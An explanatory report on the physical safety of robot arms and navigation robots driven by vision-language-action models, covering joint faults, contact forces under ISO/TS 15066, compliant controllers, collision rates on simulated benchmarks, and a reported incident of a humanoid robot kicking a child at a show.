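Some controllers stop the arm before a joint reaches its limit. A controller from the software company PickNik predicts in every cycle whether the joint could still brake in time, and stops the arm if it could not. The prediction starts from the last commanded state instead of the measured one, so it may be inaccurate when the arm lags behind its commands.

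### Locked, restricted and stiff joints

A joint at its limit can no longer move further in one direction, even if the VLA keeps commanding it to. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, studied a more severe version of this on a simulated seven-joint Franka arm. They impaired one joint at a time in one of three ways:

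- locking it for the whole run
- restricting it to 5% or 3% of its normal range, centred on its current position
- multiplying its friction by 150, 200 or 300.

They tested π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, on 40 LIBERO tasks, with 50 runs of each task for every condition. Without a fault, π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of runs. The table numbers the joints from the base and shows π0.5's success rate when each one was impaired.

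| Impaired joint | Locked | 5% of normal range | 150 times the friction | 300 times the friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.4% | 85.5% | 69.4% | 60.5% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 64.3% | 34.0% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 81.6% | 46.6% | 44.0% |
| 4 (elbow) | 5.1% | 11.8% | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 87.0% | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| 6 | 86.9% | 91.7% | 87.9% | 89.0% |
| 7 | 66.7% | 71.4% | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| Average | 48.4% | 61.3% | 61.4% | 55.1% |

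OpenVLA-OFT showed a similar pattern, with an average of 42.3% for locked joints. The second joint and the elbow matter most. The second joint mainly raises and lowers the hand, so locking it makes many tasks physically impossible. Jo and colleagues link the differences between joints to how much of its range each joint normally uses and how far it moves the hand per radian, as given by its column in the Jacobian.

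They argue that impossible tasks alone cannot explain the friction results, since a stiff joint can still reach every angle. The second joint is the best evidence for this. With 150 times the normal friction, the robot still succeeded 64.3% of the time, compared with 0% when the joint was locked and 96.6% under normal conditions. For the other six joints, success rates at the highest friction were within 7 percentage points of those with the joint locked, so the friction may have come close to locking them.

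Correcting the inverse kinematics did not help. The researchers specified which joint was locked and had a solver move the others to bring the hand as close as possible to its target, but average success fell slightly, from 48.4% to 46.8%. Jo and colleagues explain that the solver corrects each step separately, while small remaining errors and unusual postures still carry the arm away from the movements the VLA learned. In another test, they released the locked joint partway through a run, and π0.5 recovered less often the longer the joint had been locked. A version of π0.5 trained to withstand noisy commands also did no better with locked joints, at 47.5%.

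A small added network worked better. It infers from recent joint movements which joint is impaired and adjusts the VLA's hand displacements to keep the arm near its normal path. This raised average success with locked joints to 55.2% without reducing success on a healthy arm. However, success stayed at 0% when the second joint was locked and at 5.4% when the elbow was locked.

How much each joint matters depends on the arm and the task. With either of two joints near the wrist locked on a physical WidowX arm, π0.5 failed every attempt to pick up a bowl and put it down. On the simulated Franka arm, its success rate had stayed above 85% when the joints with the same numbers were locked. None of these tests counted collisions, so the figures measure how often an impaired joint stops a VLA from finishing its task, but not how often it causes the arm to hit something.

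## How does a small position error become a dangerous force?

If the VLA sets the cup's target 10 mm below the tabletop, the arm presses the cup against the surface like a compressed spring. Once the arm and cup stop moving, the force is roughly the arm's stiffness times the target's depth below the surface.

| Stiffness of the arm | Force from a 1 mm error | Force from a 10 mm error |
|---|---|---|
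| 300 N/m | 0.3 N | 3 N |
| 3,000 N/m | 3 N | 30 N |
| 50,000 N/m | 50 N | 500 N |

At a stiffness of 50,000 N/m, the 10 mm error makes the robot press down on the cup with about the weight of a 50 kg person. Many industrial position controllers also add up the remaining error over time, so the force keeps rising.

The table assumes a rigid surface. A real surface also gives a little, so the robot and the surface act as two springs in series:

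combined stiffness = (robot × surface) / (robot + surface)

If an arm with a stiffness of 3,000 N/m presses on foam of the same stiffness, the combined stiffness is 1,500 N/m, and a 10 mm error produces 15 N instead of the 30 N it would produce against a rigid surface. The softer of the two has more influence on the combined stiffness, so a soft arm keeps the force low even on a hard table. With a stiff arm, the force depends mostly on the stiffness of the object it presses on. The usual contact model uses 75,000 N/m for a person's hand, so an arm of 50,000 N/m would press on it with 300 N after a 10 mm error.

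Mai, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *CR-VLA-Force* that people steering a rigid arm with a gamepad often trigger protective stops this way. So when the researchers recorded demonstrations, they used force readings to add a virtual spring between the arm and the surface. Their formula for the resulting stiffness is the same as the one above.

### Controllers that act like springs

Engineers can set an arm's stiffness in software. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CompVLA*, give the usual target behaviour, in which the hand responds to contact like a weight on a damped spring:

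contact force = virtual mass × acceleration + damping × speed + stiffness × displacement

An impedance controller measures how far the hand is from its target and sets joint torques that produce the force a spring would exert at that distance. An admittance controller measures the contact force, calculates how far that force would compress or stretch the spring, and moves the arm to the corresponding position. This suits arms that accept only position commands. With a stiffness of 500 N/m and a contact force of 10 N, the hand settles 20 mm from its target under either controller.

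A robot arm's stiffness can differ by direction. When wiping a whiteboard, the arm should be stiff along the board so that it follows the path, and soft towards the board so that an error in distance changes the pressure only slightly.

### Impact and clamping

A soft arm can still hit hard, because its moving mass has to stop. The force of the first blow depends mainly on the arm's speed and mass, and much less on the size of the position error. If a 3 mm error is enough to make the cup strike someone's hand, a 30 mm error causes much the same first blow.

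*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives the impact formula behind ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification with contact limits for robots that work near people. The formula treats the robot and the body part as two masses connected by a spring that represents the soft tissue.

1. The robot, with an effective mass of m_R, approaches at speed v. The body part, with a mass of m_H, is at rest.
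2. The tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed.
3. By then, the tissue has absorbed an energy of ½μv², where μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H).
4. A spring of stiffness k that holds this much energy pushes back with a force of F = v√(μk).

The effective mass is how heavy the arm feels at the point of contact, which varies with the arm's posture and the direction of impact. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) gives the specification's approximation as the payload plus half the mass of the arm's moving parts.

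The force limit depends on whether the person can get away. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* distinguishes quasi-static contact, which clamps a body part in place, from transient contact, which only pushes it aside. ISO/TS 15066 defines transient contact as lasting less than half a second and generally allows at least twice as much force for it. According to Zanella and colleagues, Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for industrial robot applications, keeps these limits unchanged. The gripper manufacturer Robotiq notes that the annex is informative, so the limits are not strictly binding, but that industry uses them as its benchmark.

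| Body region | Clamped: force | Clamped: pressure | Transient: force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | no higher limit given |
| Chest | 140 N | 120 N/cm² on the breastbone | 280 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 190 to 300 N/cm², depending on the spot | 280 N |

These limits can be used in the formula to find the maximum permissible speed. Suppose the arm holding the cup has 16 kg of moving parts, and the gripper and cup add 1 kg. Its effective mass is then 9 kg. In the specification, a hand has a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 N/m. If the hand is free to recoil, μ is 0.56 kg, and each metre per second of speed produces about 205 N. With a limit of 280 N, the arm may move at up to 280/205, or 1.36 m/s.

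The result is very different if the hand is lying on the table when the cup comes down on it. *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains that a body part that cannot recoil may have to absorb all of the robot's kinetic energy. In this example, a free hand absorbs only about 6% of it. For the hand on the table, μ is the robot's full 9 kg, and each metre per second of speed produces about 822 N.

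| Situation | Force limit | Permissible speed |
|---|---|---|
| The hand is free to recoil | 280 N | 1.36 m/s |
| The hand is on the table, and the robot backs off within half a second | 280 N | 0.34 m/s |
| The cup traps the hand against the table | 140 N | 0.17 m/s |

*3D Collision-Force-Map* calculated similar speeds for two real arms. A Universal Robots arm could move at 0.13 m/s under the clamping limit and 0.26 m/s under the transient limit. A lighter KUKA arm could move at 0.16 m/s and 0.32 m/s under the same two limits.

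A robot can therefore exceed a force limit even at low speed. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a reduced-speed mode in the final draft of ISO 10218-2 that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. In the example, a robot moving at 0.25 m/s would press a trapped hand with a peak force of 205 N, which is within the limit for transient contact but well above the limit for clamping.

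A VLA cannot reduce the force of the initial impact once contact has begun. The force on a free hand peaks after about 4 milliseconds, by which time even a 1 kHz servo has run only four times. A low stiffness setting hardly helps either, because the arm's momentum causes nearly all of this peak. The main ways to reduce the peak are to move more slowly, use a lighter arm or add padding.

Stiffness matters more after the first peak in force because the robot's motors keep pushing, whereas the impact formula assumes that no outside force acts on the two masses. Suppose the arm moves at the permissible 0.17 m/s and traps the hand at the start of a half-second action chunk. By the end of the chunk, the arm's target position may be 8.5 cm beyond the surface of the hand. An arm with a stiffness of 3,000 N/m would then press with about 245 N, far above the 140 N limit, while an arm of 500 N/m would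 press with about 42 N. The speed limit therefore protects a trapped hand only if the arm is also soft or stops in time.

The ISO limits are uncertain. They come mainly from a University of Mainz study that measured when 100 healthy adults began to feel pain at 29 places on the body. Children and frail people may be more sensitive. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that pain began below the limits, but participants could bear more than the limits allow. Only a few participants who reached their maximum bearable pain had minor bruises. A blunt contact within the limits may therefore hurt, but it is unlikely to cause serious injury.

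### Why a sharp tool changes the calculation

A force that is harmless across a palm can pierce the skin at a point, because injury also depends on pressure, which is force divided by area. The Mainz researchers pressed a metal piece with a flat 1.4 cm² face and rounded edges against people, according to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025). A force of 140 N on that face gives a pressure of 100 N/cm², below the limits for every region in the table. The same force on a 1 by 5 mm screwdriver tip gives 2,800 N/cm².

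A small position error is then enough to cause harm. If the target is 3 mm too deep and the arm's stiffness is 3,000 N/m, the arm pushes with only 9 N. At the screwdriver tip, that force produces a pressure of 180 N/cm², which is above the limit for the face and just below the lowest limit for a hand.

The permissible speed falls too. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculated from pressure a limit of 0.50 m/s for an arm with about 24 kg of moving parts that strikes a person's chest with a 1 cm² surface, and 0.025 m/s for the same arm with the screwdriver tip. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the model treats tissue as a compressible spring and does not account for a tip that breaks the skin. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* notes that ISO/TS 15066 does not permit sharp shapes on the surface of a robot meant for contact with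 people.

A manufacturer can round off the arm's edges, but a general-purpose robot may also pick up a knife. In *Force-Modulated Dexterity* (Yuan, Held and colleagues, 2026), a robot hand cut paper with a utility knife while pressing down with an average of 3.6 to 5.3 N, depending on the controller. That is less than 4% of the force limit for a clamped hand. A force threshold that suits a bare gripper is therefore far too high for one holding a blade, and the arm's force sensor cannot detect whether the gripper is holding one.

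### Policies that command only positions

Most VLAs output where the hand should go but not how hard it may press. Kim and colleagues tested how this affects contact tasks on a Franka Research 3 arm. The robot had to erase letters from a whiteboard, tip a box by pushing it, and press the small button of a cup dispenser. They trained each model on 100 demonstrations per task and tested it in three rounds of 20 attempts. An attempt ended early if the arm's built-in safety stop detected too much force.

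The comparison included π0, which outputs only motion, and two variants that also receive contact information, ForceVLA through force readings and TA-VLA through joint torques. The robot still executes only the variants' position targets. CompVLA, the researchers' own model, also outputs a stiffness for each direction. The whiteboard figures show the share of letters erased, and the others show the share of successful attempts.

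| Model | Whiteboard | Tipping the box | Dispenser button | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 17.8% | 31.7% | 45.0% | 31.5% |
| TA-VLA | 52.8% | 26.7% | 0% | 26.5% |
| ForceVLA | 68.1% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 54.4% |
| CompVLA | 92.9% | 73.3% | 35.0% | 67.1% |

When the position-only models failed, the hand typically either lost contact with the object or pressed so hard that it triggered the safety stop. Kim and colleagues do not count the two kinds of failure separately.

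All the models used the same type of impedance controller, and for the position-only models the researchers fixed its stiffness at 500 N/m, which is not especially stiff. At that setting, a 10 mm error adds only 5 N, so the safety stops probably came from errors of several centimetres. Low stiffness gives some protection against small errors, but not against a target far inside the board.

CompVLA presses on a surface by placing its target position behind it. It learned from recorded forces, with a rule that lowers the stiffness from 500 N/m in light contact to 200 N/m at 15 N and above. For a force of 10 N, the rule gives about 307 N/m, so the target has to be 33 mm behind the surface. If the target is off by 5 mm, the force changes by only 1.5 N.

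The depth and the stiffness have to match. Removing the shift in CompVLA's target while keeping its stiffness cut the share of letters erased from 96% to 7% in a smaller test, because the arm no longer pressed hard enough. Compliance also doesn't help the robot reach the right place. On the dispenser, CompVLA reached the button in 45% of attempts and π0 in 52.5%. But once the hand was at or near the button, CompVLA pressed it successfully in 92.5% of attempts and π0 in 67.5%.

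Tests that score only the result can miss excessive force, so *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added a force rule to eight simulated tasks, such as inserting a peg, opening a drawer and putting a mug in a microwave. A trial ended as a failure if the force at the wrist exceeded 30 N in three consecutive readings. The researchers tested three models, π0, OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B, first with their usual controllers and then with a compliant one.

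For the compliant controller, a separate vision-language model used the scene and the force readings to set a new stiffness about every half second. A faster loop, at 1,000 cycles a second, could cut this stiffness by up to 80% when the measured force became too high.

Under the 30 N rule, the average success rate was 9.86% with the usual controllers and 17.29% with the compliant one. The best result on any task rose from 54% to 76%. Six of the eight tasks came from LIBERO, where the best open models normally succeed in more than 90% of runs. The force rule may explain much of that gap, but the researchers also picked tasks with difficult contact, and trials could fail by running out of time. They report that the usual controllers broke the 30 N rule often and the compliant one much less, but they give no rates.

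The compliant controller also worked on a physical Franka arm with π0.5, wiping a whiteboard at a stiffness of 400 to 600 N/m and pushing a 3 kg box at 800 to 1,000 N/m. The plotted forces stayed within the limit. Without a comparison run, these results do not show how much of the safety came from the controller.

*PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) tested π0.5 in 144 simulated contact trials. When the model's actions went straight to the robot, it broke the test's safety limits, which included force and torque, in 12.5% of trials. A filter on its commands reduced this to 4.2% and left its task success unchanged at 26.4%.

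### Wrong targets and measured forces

Mai and colleagues tested force control on a UR5e arm that had to wipe a whiteboard while pressing with 40 N. The arm makes a protective stop at 75 N, which left a margin of 35 N. At a stiffness of 2,500 N/m, a target 14 mm too deep would use up that margin, compared with only 0.7 mm at 50,000 N/m.

The CC-VLA model outputs a desired force along with each position. It runs only once a second, but a controller running at 500 Hz compares the desired force with the measured one and adjusts the arm's stiffness between 400 and 2,500 N/m. The researchers ran 24 or 25 trials per condition, with the board at its usual height and then 6 cm lower than in any demonstration. The table shows how far, on average, the force was from the demonstrated 40 N.

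| Model | Force error at the usual height | Force error with the board 6 cm lower |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | no figure | 81% |
| π0.5 | 76% | 82% |
| π0 with force readings | 28% | 38% |
| ForceVLA | 36% | 52% |
| CC-VLA | 5.5% | 8.8% |

Both π0 and π0.5 pressed hard enough to trigger protective stops. Giving π0 force readings helped considerably, even though the robot still executed only the model's position targets. CC-VLA's fast controller reduced the error further. Without that controller, CC-VLA's error was 17.7% at the usual height. With a fixed low stiffness, the error was 7.9%, so most of the controller's benefit did not depend on varying the stiffness.

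Lowering the board makes the task harder, but it is less dangerous than raising it. A robot that still aims for the old height stops short of the lowered board and presses too lightly or not at all. Mai and colleagues did not test the opposite case, but if the board were 6 cm higher and the robot did not correct for it, an arm with a stiffness of 2,500 N/m would press with an extra 150 N.

A policy also has to interpret the forces it receives. In *FR-VLA* (2026), a robot inserting a network cable jammed the plug twice. Each time, it pulled back when the force rose and tried again, and it eventually succeeded. The model uses camera images and the instruction to estimate which phase of the task it is in, then weights force according to that phase. It succeeded in 90% of 20 trials on a gear-assembly task, compared with 70% for a version that weighted force only by its size. A falling force can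 be as informative as a rising one, because it may mean that the plug is coming free.

### The costs of compliance

A soft arm sags under whatever it carries. If a full cup weighs 0.4 kg and the controller does not account for the weight, an arm with a stiffness of 500 N/m sags by about 8 mm, and one with a stiffness of 3,000 N/m sags by 1.3 mm. Lifting the 3 kg box that was pushed in Zhang and colleagues' test would make even a 1,000 N/m arm sag by 29 mm. The controller can cancel the sag if it is given the weight, but a VLA often handles objects that nobody has weighed.

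Making the whole robot soft can also ruin a task. Yuan and colleagues compared three controllers while a person steered a robot arm with a five-fingered hand. One was stiff, one was equally soft in every direction, and one gave way only in directions that suited the task. When the hand picked up a playing card, for instance, the third controller let a fingertip retreat from the table if it pressed with more than 3 N, but left the rest of the movement unchanged.

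| Measure | Stiff | Soft in every direction | Soft in chosen directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful card pickups | 90.9% | 37.5% | 93.8% |
| Time above the force threshold, card | 13.0% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Downward force on the knife | 4.4 N | 5.3 N | 3.6 N |
| Turns of a nut per attempt | 23.7 | 17.0 | 20.3 |
| Turns of a screwdriver per attempt | 4.2 | 14.6 | 34.7 |

The uniformly soft controller pressed harder on the knife than the stiff one did, so compliance in the wrong directions does not guarantee a lower force. Choosing which directions to make compliant worked better in most of these tasks, but the researchers had to specify those directions for each task. To do the same for a new task, a robot has to work out the right directions by itself.

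Changing the stiffness during contact can make the arm unstable. Suppose an arm with a stiffness of 200 N/m presses on a surface with a force of 10 N because its target position is 5 cm below the surface. If the software suddenly raises the stiffness to 2,000 N/m, the force jumps to 100 N and the virtual spring gains 2.25 joules, although nothing has moved. If the surface then gives way, the spring releases its energy. Without damping, it could accelerate an effective mass of 9 kg to about 0.75 m/s, more than four times the permissible speed for a trapped hand in the earlier example. If the stiffness repeatedly rises and falls at the wrong moments, the arm can gain energy each time and start to bounce.

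Proofs that an impedance controller is stable often assume constant stiffness. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the proof behind their controller therefore does not guarantee CompVLA's stability. Mai and colleagues limit how fast the stiffness may rise. Cao and colleagues instead limit the energy available for changes, using what is called an energy tank. Damping adds energy to the tank, and each increase in stiffness or virtual mass uses some. If the tank is too low, the software makes only part of the change. The aim is passivity, meaning the controller never gives out more energy than it has stored or received.

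In a test of 1,000 deliberately bad settings for stiffness, damping and virtual mass, 50.5% broke the passivity condition without the method's correction, and none did with it. The condition in this test concerned how fast the virtual mass rose relative to the damping.

Passivity does not limit peak force, so a heavy arm can be passive and still hit someone hard. Cao and colleagues therefore added a separate force monitor, which slows the arm to 40% of its speed when the sideways force reaches 15 N and stops it at 25 N. In 192 simulated attempts to insert a connector, their full system never broke the passivity condition, but it still exceeded the force or torque limits in 4.7% of attempts. A simpler controller with an energy tank exceeded them in only 0.5% of attempts but completed fewer insertions (26.0% compared with 31.8%).

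On a physical arm, the full system inserted the connector in 27 of 30 attempts, and the simpler controller did so in 18 of 30. Neither reached even the lower force threshold. The full system's sideways error averaged 0.18 mm, compared with 0.62 mm for the simpler controller, so better positioning may explain part of its higher success rate.

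## How often do these failures happen in tests and in the field?

Most of the available collision figures for AI-controlled robots come from simulated tests with obstacles close to the robot's path. These figures show how a model behaves in difficult scenes, but not how often it hits something in ordinary use. There is much less evidence from the field, and it consists mainly of news stories and injury reports.

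### Obstacles on the table

The standard LIBERO tasks reveal little about collisions because objects are seldom in the arm's way. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced SafeLIBERO, which adds everyday objects such as milk cartons to 16 of the tasks. At Level I, the obstacle is close to the object the robot must pick up, and at Level II it blocks the robot's path. Each task has 50 random layouts per level, for a total of 1,600 runs. A collision does not end a run, so the robot can knock something over and still complete the task.

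In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues at Caltech (2026) repeated the test with π0.5 and no safety filter. The table's last column shows the safe-success rate, the share of runs in which the robot completed the task without a collision.

| Task group | Completed the task | Avoided collisions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (the layout varies) | 57.8% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Object (the target object varies) | 49.5% | 26.8% | 20.8% |
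| Goal (the instruction varies) | 49.8% | 27.8% | 20.0% |
| Long (several steps in a row) | 39.5% | 17.0% | 13.2% |
| All | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% |

Out of 100 typical runs, the robot completed the task without a collision in 18 and with one in 31. It failed with a collision in 46 and without one in 5. Nearly two-thirds of the successful runs included a collision, which a test of task success alone would have missed. Some collisions also cause the task to fail. Hu and colleagues describe the robot knocking over an obstacle that then hides the target object.

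π0.5 collided in 82.9% of runs in the original tests by Hu and colleagues, and other groups found similar rates on the same scenes. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) reports 83.4%. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 82%, with rates from 64.5% to 95% depending on the task group and level. OpenVLA-OFT did no better in the original tests, colliding in 80.5% to 94% of runs, depending on the task group.

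These rates partly reflect the model's training. Wilkinson and colleagues used a version of π0.5 trained on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, in which obstacles rarely matter, so it had seen few, if any, examples of how to move around a milk carton. The results show what can happen when someone leaves an unexpected object on the table, which is common in a home or workshop. They do not mean that π0.5 hits something in three-quarters of all its tasks, or that it could not learn to avoid obstacles.

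The problem also appears on physical robots. Wilkinson and colleagues trained π0.5 on 430 demonstrations of a Franka arm putting a banana in a bowl, with no obstacles on the table. When they added clutter, the arm still completed the task but hit several objects on the way.

### Obstacles that move

Agarwal also tested π0.5 with obstacles that moved at 5 cm per second, using 624 simulated runs for each type of movement. The table shows the results without a filter.

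| Movement of the obstacle | Collision | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 53.5% | 14.7% |
| Circles with a radius of 2.5 cm | 78.9% | 66.0% | 18.6% |
| Moves 5 cm away and stops | 72.8% | 56.4% | 23.9% |
| Moves 15 cm away and stops | 53.0% | 65.4% | 39.6% |
| Moves 30 cm away and stops | 46.0% | 67.6% | 42.2% |
| Moves back and forth over 30 cm | 59.6% | 68.6% | 37.2% |
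| Average | 65.6% | 62.9% | 29.4% |

The stationary obstacle had the highest collision rate, probably because most of the moving ones left the arm's path for at least part of the run. The average is therefore lower than on SafeLIBERO, but this does not show that π0.5 reacts well to movement. Park and colleagues used obstacles designed to move adversarially during the run. Without a filter, π0.5 collided in 48.5% to 90% of these runs, depending on the task group.

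The obstacles in Agarwal's benchmark also move slowly. A hand moving at 1 m/s, as in the earlier examples, is 20 times as fast, so the benchmark's results are weak evidence of what happens when someone suddenly reaches across the table.

Agarwal repeated the comparison on a physical SO-101, a low-cost arm, while a person carried a bottle or box across its path. Without a filter, the arm completed 13 of 16 runs and touched the obstacle in 11, so at least 8 of the completed runs included contact. With only 16 runs, the true contact rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 86%.

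### Models that have seen obstacles in training

Collision rates are much lower in Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, a benchmark whose models train on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. The researchers trained eight VLAs on this data and tested them on 60 simulated tasks in four groups:

- grasping an object by a suitable part
- working alongside a simulated person
- avoiding obstacles on a table
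- avoiding a hand that is holding an object in mid-air.

Each group has three difficulty levels. The hardest uses conditions missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar obstacles, hand positions or wordings of the instruction. The researchers ran each task ten times with each of three random seeds.

A run ends in failure as soon as the robot breaks a safety rule, for example by touching a protected object or pressing too hard on a delicate one. A successful run therefore cannot include a violation, whereas on SafeLIBERO it can. The table shows each model's success rate, averaged over the three levels.

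| Model | Grasping | Working near a person | Table obstacles | Hand in mid-air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 58% | 86% | 59% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 45% | 78% | 52% | 52% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 44% | 72% | 49% | 52% |
| VLA-JEPA | 40% | 75% | 50% | 48% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 38% | 73% | 49% | 51% |
| UniVLA | 23% | 38% | 36% | 22% |
| π0 | 28% | 26% | 4% | 3% |
| OpenVLA | 6% | 9% | 10% | 7% |

In these tests, a model can have a low success rate and still cause few collisions. At the easiest level of the table-obstacle group, π0.5 completed 58.0% of runs and collided in 2.7%, so about 39% of runs failed without a collision. Cui and colleagues describe robots that stopped, moved back and forth until time ran out, got stuck in an awkward posture or picked up the wrong object.

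The collision rate rose to 6.3% when the researchers rearranged the objects on the table, and it was 10.0% at the hardest level of the group with a hand in mid-air. Even 2.7% would be a lot for a robot in regular use, because a robot that performed 100 such tasks a day would average nearly three collisions daily.

The gap between these rates and the roughly 80% on SafeLIBERO suggests that much of the SafeLIBERO result comes from a lack of obstacle training. But the gap does not measure the effect of that training, because the two benchmarks also use different scenes, obstacles and collision rules.

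### Contact during successful navigation

Mobile robots can also complete a task while bumping into things. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) introduced VLN-SAFE, a benchmark that counts contacts as simulated robots follow written directions through buildings. They tested six published navigation models on 1,839 routes. A run counts as successful if the robot stops within 3 m of its goal, even if it touched things on the way.

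Between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful runs included contact, depending on the model. OmniNav had the highest success rate, at 67.5%, and the highest share of successful runs with contact. On a second set of longer routes, that share reached 79.1% for one of the two models tested.

In the successful runs with contact, the first contact typically came 32% to 46% of the way through, well before arrival. For ETP-R1, another of the models, obstacles cut short an average of five steps in each of these runs.

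These contacts may hinder a real robot more than a simulated one. In the simulator's usual setting, a robot that walks into a wall slides along it and continues. When Pham and colleagues made walls block the robot instead, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, with the largest drop for OmniNav, from 67.5% to 31.4%. Depending on the model, 44% to 91% of the runs that had previously succeeded with contact now failed, compared with 11% to 42% of those that had succeeded without contact. The researchers also surveyed papers reporting standard results for this kind of navigation, and only three stated which setting they used.

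### What counts as a collision

The SafeLIBERO code adds up how far the obstacle has moved along each of three axes and records a collision if the total exceeds 1 mm. A shift of 0.4 mm along two axes and 0.3 mm along the third counts as a collision, even though the obstacle has moved only 0.64 mm in a straight line. The rule also counts cases where the robot never touches the obstacle, such as when another object pushes it.

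The collision rate depends on what counts as a collision. In Agarwal's moving-obstacle tests without a filter, the average rate was 65.6% under the 1 mm rule but 53.9% when only recorded contact between the robot and the obstacle counted. Raising the threshold to 10 mm makes less difference. In the stationary-obstacle tests without a filter, more than nine in ten collisions moved the obstacle by over 10 mm, and the median movement was 14.8 cm. The high rate on SafeLIBERO therefore does not come mainly from counting tiny nudges.

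Simulated objects have two shapes, a detailed one for the camera images and a simpler one for calculating contact. The simpler shape can extend beyond the visible surface, so the simulator may record a contact while a gap is still visible. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore counted a recorded contact only if the visible shapes overlapped, though they also counted cases where the obstacle moved without a recorded contact. About 89% of the unfiltered model's collisions passed the overlap check. If that share applies to whole runs, their collision rate of 76.9% would have been about 86% without the check, close to the other groups' figures.

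The check matters more when comparing a model with and without a filter. Only 41% of the collisions recorded with the paper's own filter passed the check, so a raw count would have understated the filter's benefit.

A rule for detecting collisions can also miss most contacts. Some navigation software infers a collision only when the robot tries to move forward but stays where it is, so it misses a robot sliding along a wall. In tests by Pham and colleagues, this rule missed 78% to 88% of the runs with contact. For ETP-R1, it detected contact in 6.4% of successful runs, while the simulator recorded contact in 41.7%.

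None of these counts measures harm. VLN-SAFE records that an obstacle shortened a step, but not the force or speed of the contact. SafeLIBERO gives the same score to a robot that nudges a carton by 2 mm and one that knocks it off the table. LIBERO-Safety includes a force limit, but only for contact between the gripper and certain delicate objects.

### How much of this is low-level action error?

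A robot may knock over a glass because it moved imprecisely or made a perception error. It may also have detected the glass but never learned to go around it, and so accurately followed a path that runs through the glass.

The last case is hard to classify. It fits the definition of a low-level action error because the goal and the order of steps are right but the motor commands are wrong. However, the error is large and likely to recur whenever the glass is in the same place, and more precise motor control would not fix it.

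Imprecise motion seems to explain only a minority of the SafeLIBERO collisions. The best open VLAs rarely fail the original LIBERO tasks, so their movements are usually accurate enough to grasp and place objects, and adding an obstacle does not by itself make the arm less precise. An arm that strayed a few millimetres from a planned detour would also tend to graze the obstacle, but the median obstacle moved nearly 15 cm. This distance is weaker evidence, because a lightly touched bottle can tip over and roll away.

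Results from Cui and colleagues also suggest that the model can detect obstacles and use them to choose a path, at least after suitable training. When they removed the obstacles from a LIBERO-Safety scene, their trained π0.5 took a direct path to the target instead of repeating the detours in its demonstrations. However, the training may also have made its movements more precise, so the lower collision rate could come from better path choice, more precise movement, or both.

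Evidence from inside the model is less conclusive. Park and colleagues found that a few of π0.5's attention heads, the parts of the network that select which information to combine, reliably pick out the object the robot is about to approach. The model therefore usually locates its target, but this finding does not show whether it also detects the obstacle next to the target.

Comparing the two SafeLIBERO levels does not settle the question either. In tests by Park and colleagues, the unfiltered model collided in an average of 88% of runs with the obstacle close to the target and 77% with it in the path. Imprecise motion could explain the higher rate near the target, where there is less room, but so could a gripper that ignores the obstacle and approaches as usual.

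VLN-SAFE tests more directly whether navigation models collide because they narrowly choose the wrong movement. If they do, a safe alternative should score almost as well as the chosen movement. Pham and colleagues checked this for decisions that led to a collision within three steps, using the five models that score several options. Only 0.4% to 4.0% of these decisions had a safe alternative with a score close to the chosen one. Most of the collisions therefore did not result from a narrow choice between movements, although the test cannot show whether the model failed to detect the obstacle or detected it but did not avoid it.

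Sometimes the camera images do not contain enough information to identify a collision. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested three vision-language models, two general-purpose and one trained for robotics, on short clips of a simulated robot. On average, the models recognized only 21% of the robot's collisions with furniture and other parts of the scene. An expert given only the views from the robot's arm and the person's head also struggled with these collisions, because neither view shows the robot's whole body and a light contact leaves no visible trace. The models judged clips rather than controlling the robot, so their error rates do not apply to VLAs.

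SafeLIBERO, LIBERO-Safety and VLN-SAFE record collisions but do not assign a cause to each one. Researchers could narrow down the cause by running the same scene again without the obstacle. If the arm follows the same path both times, the model did not account for the obstacle. If the arm steers around the obstacle but clips its edge, the cause is more likely to be imprecise motion or a misjudged position.

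### Incidents outside the laboratory

In early June 2026, a video spread online of a humanoid robot kicking a boy in the stomach during a show at a tourist park in Xinjiang, China. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* identifies the robot as a G1 from the Chinese company Unitree. It cites a Shanghai Daily report that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his mother complained of a slow response from staff.

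*The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026), an Asia Business Daily article citing the news agency Yonhap, reports that a boy leaned in close while a robot was performing a spinning kick. Lim describes such shows as demonstrations of programmed movements.

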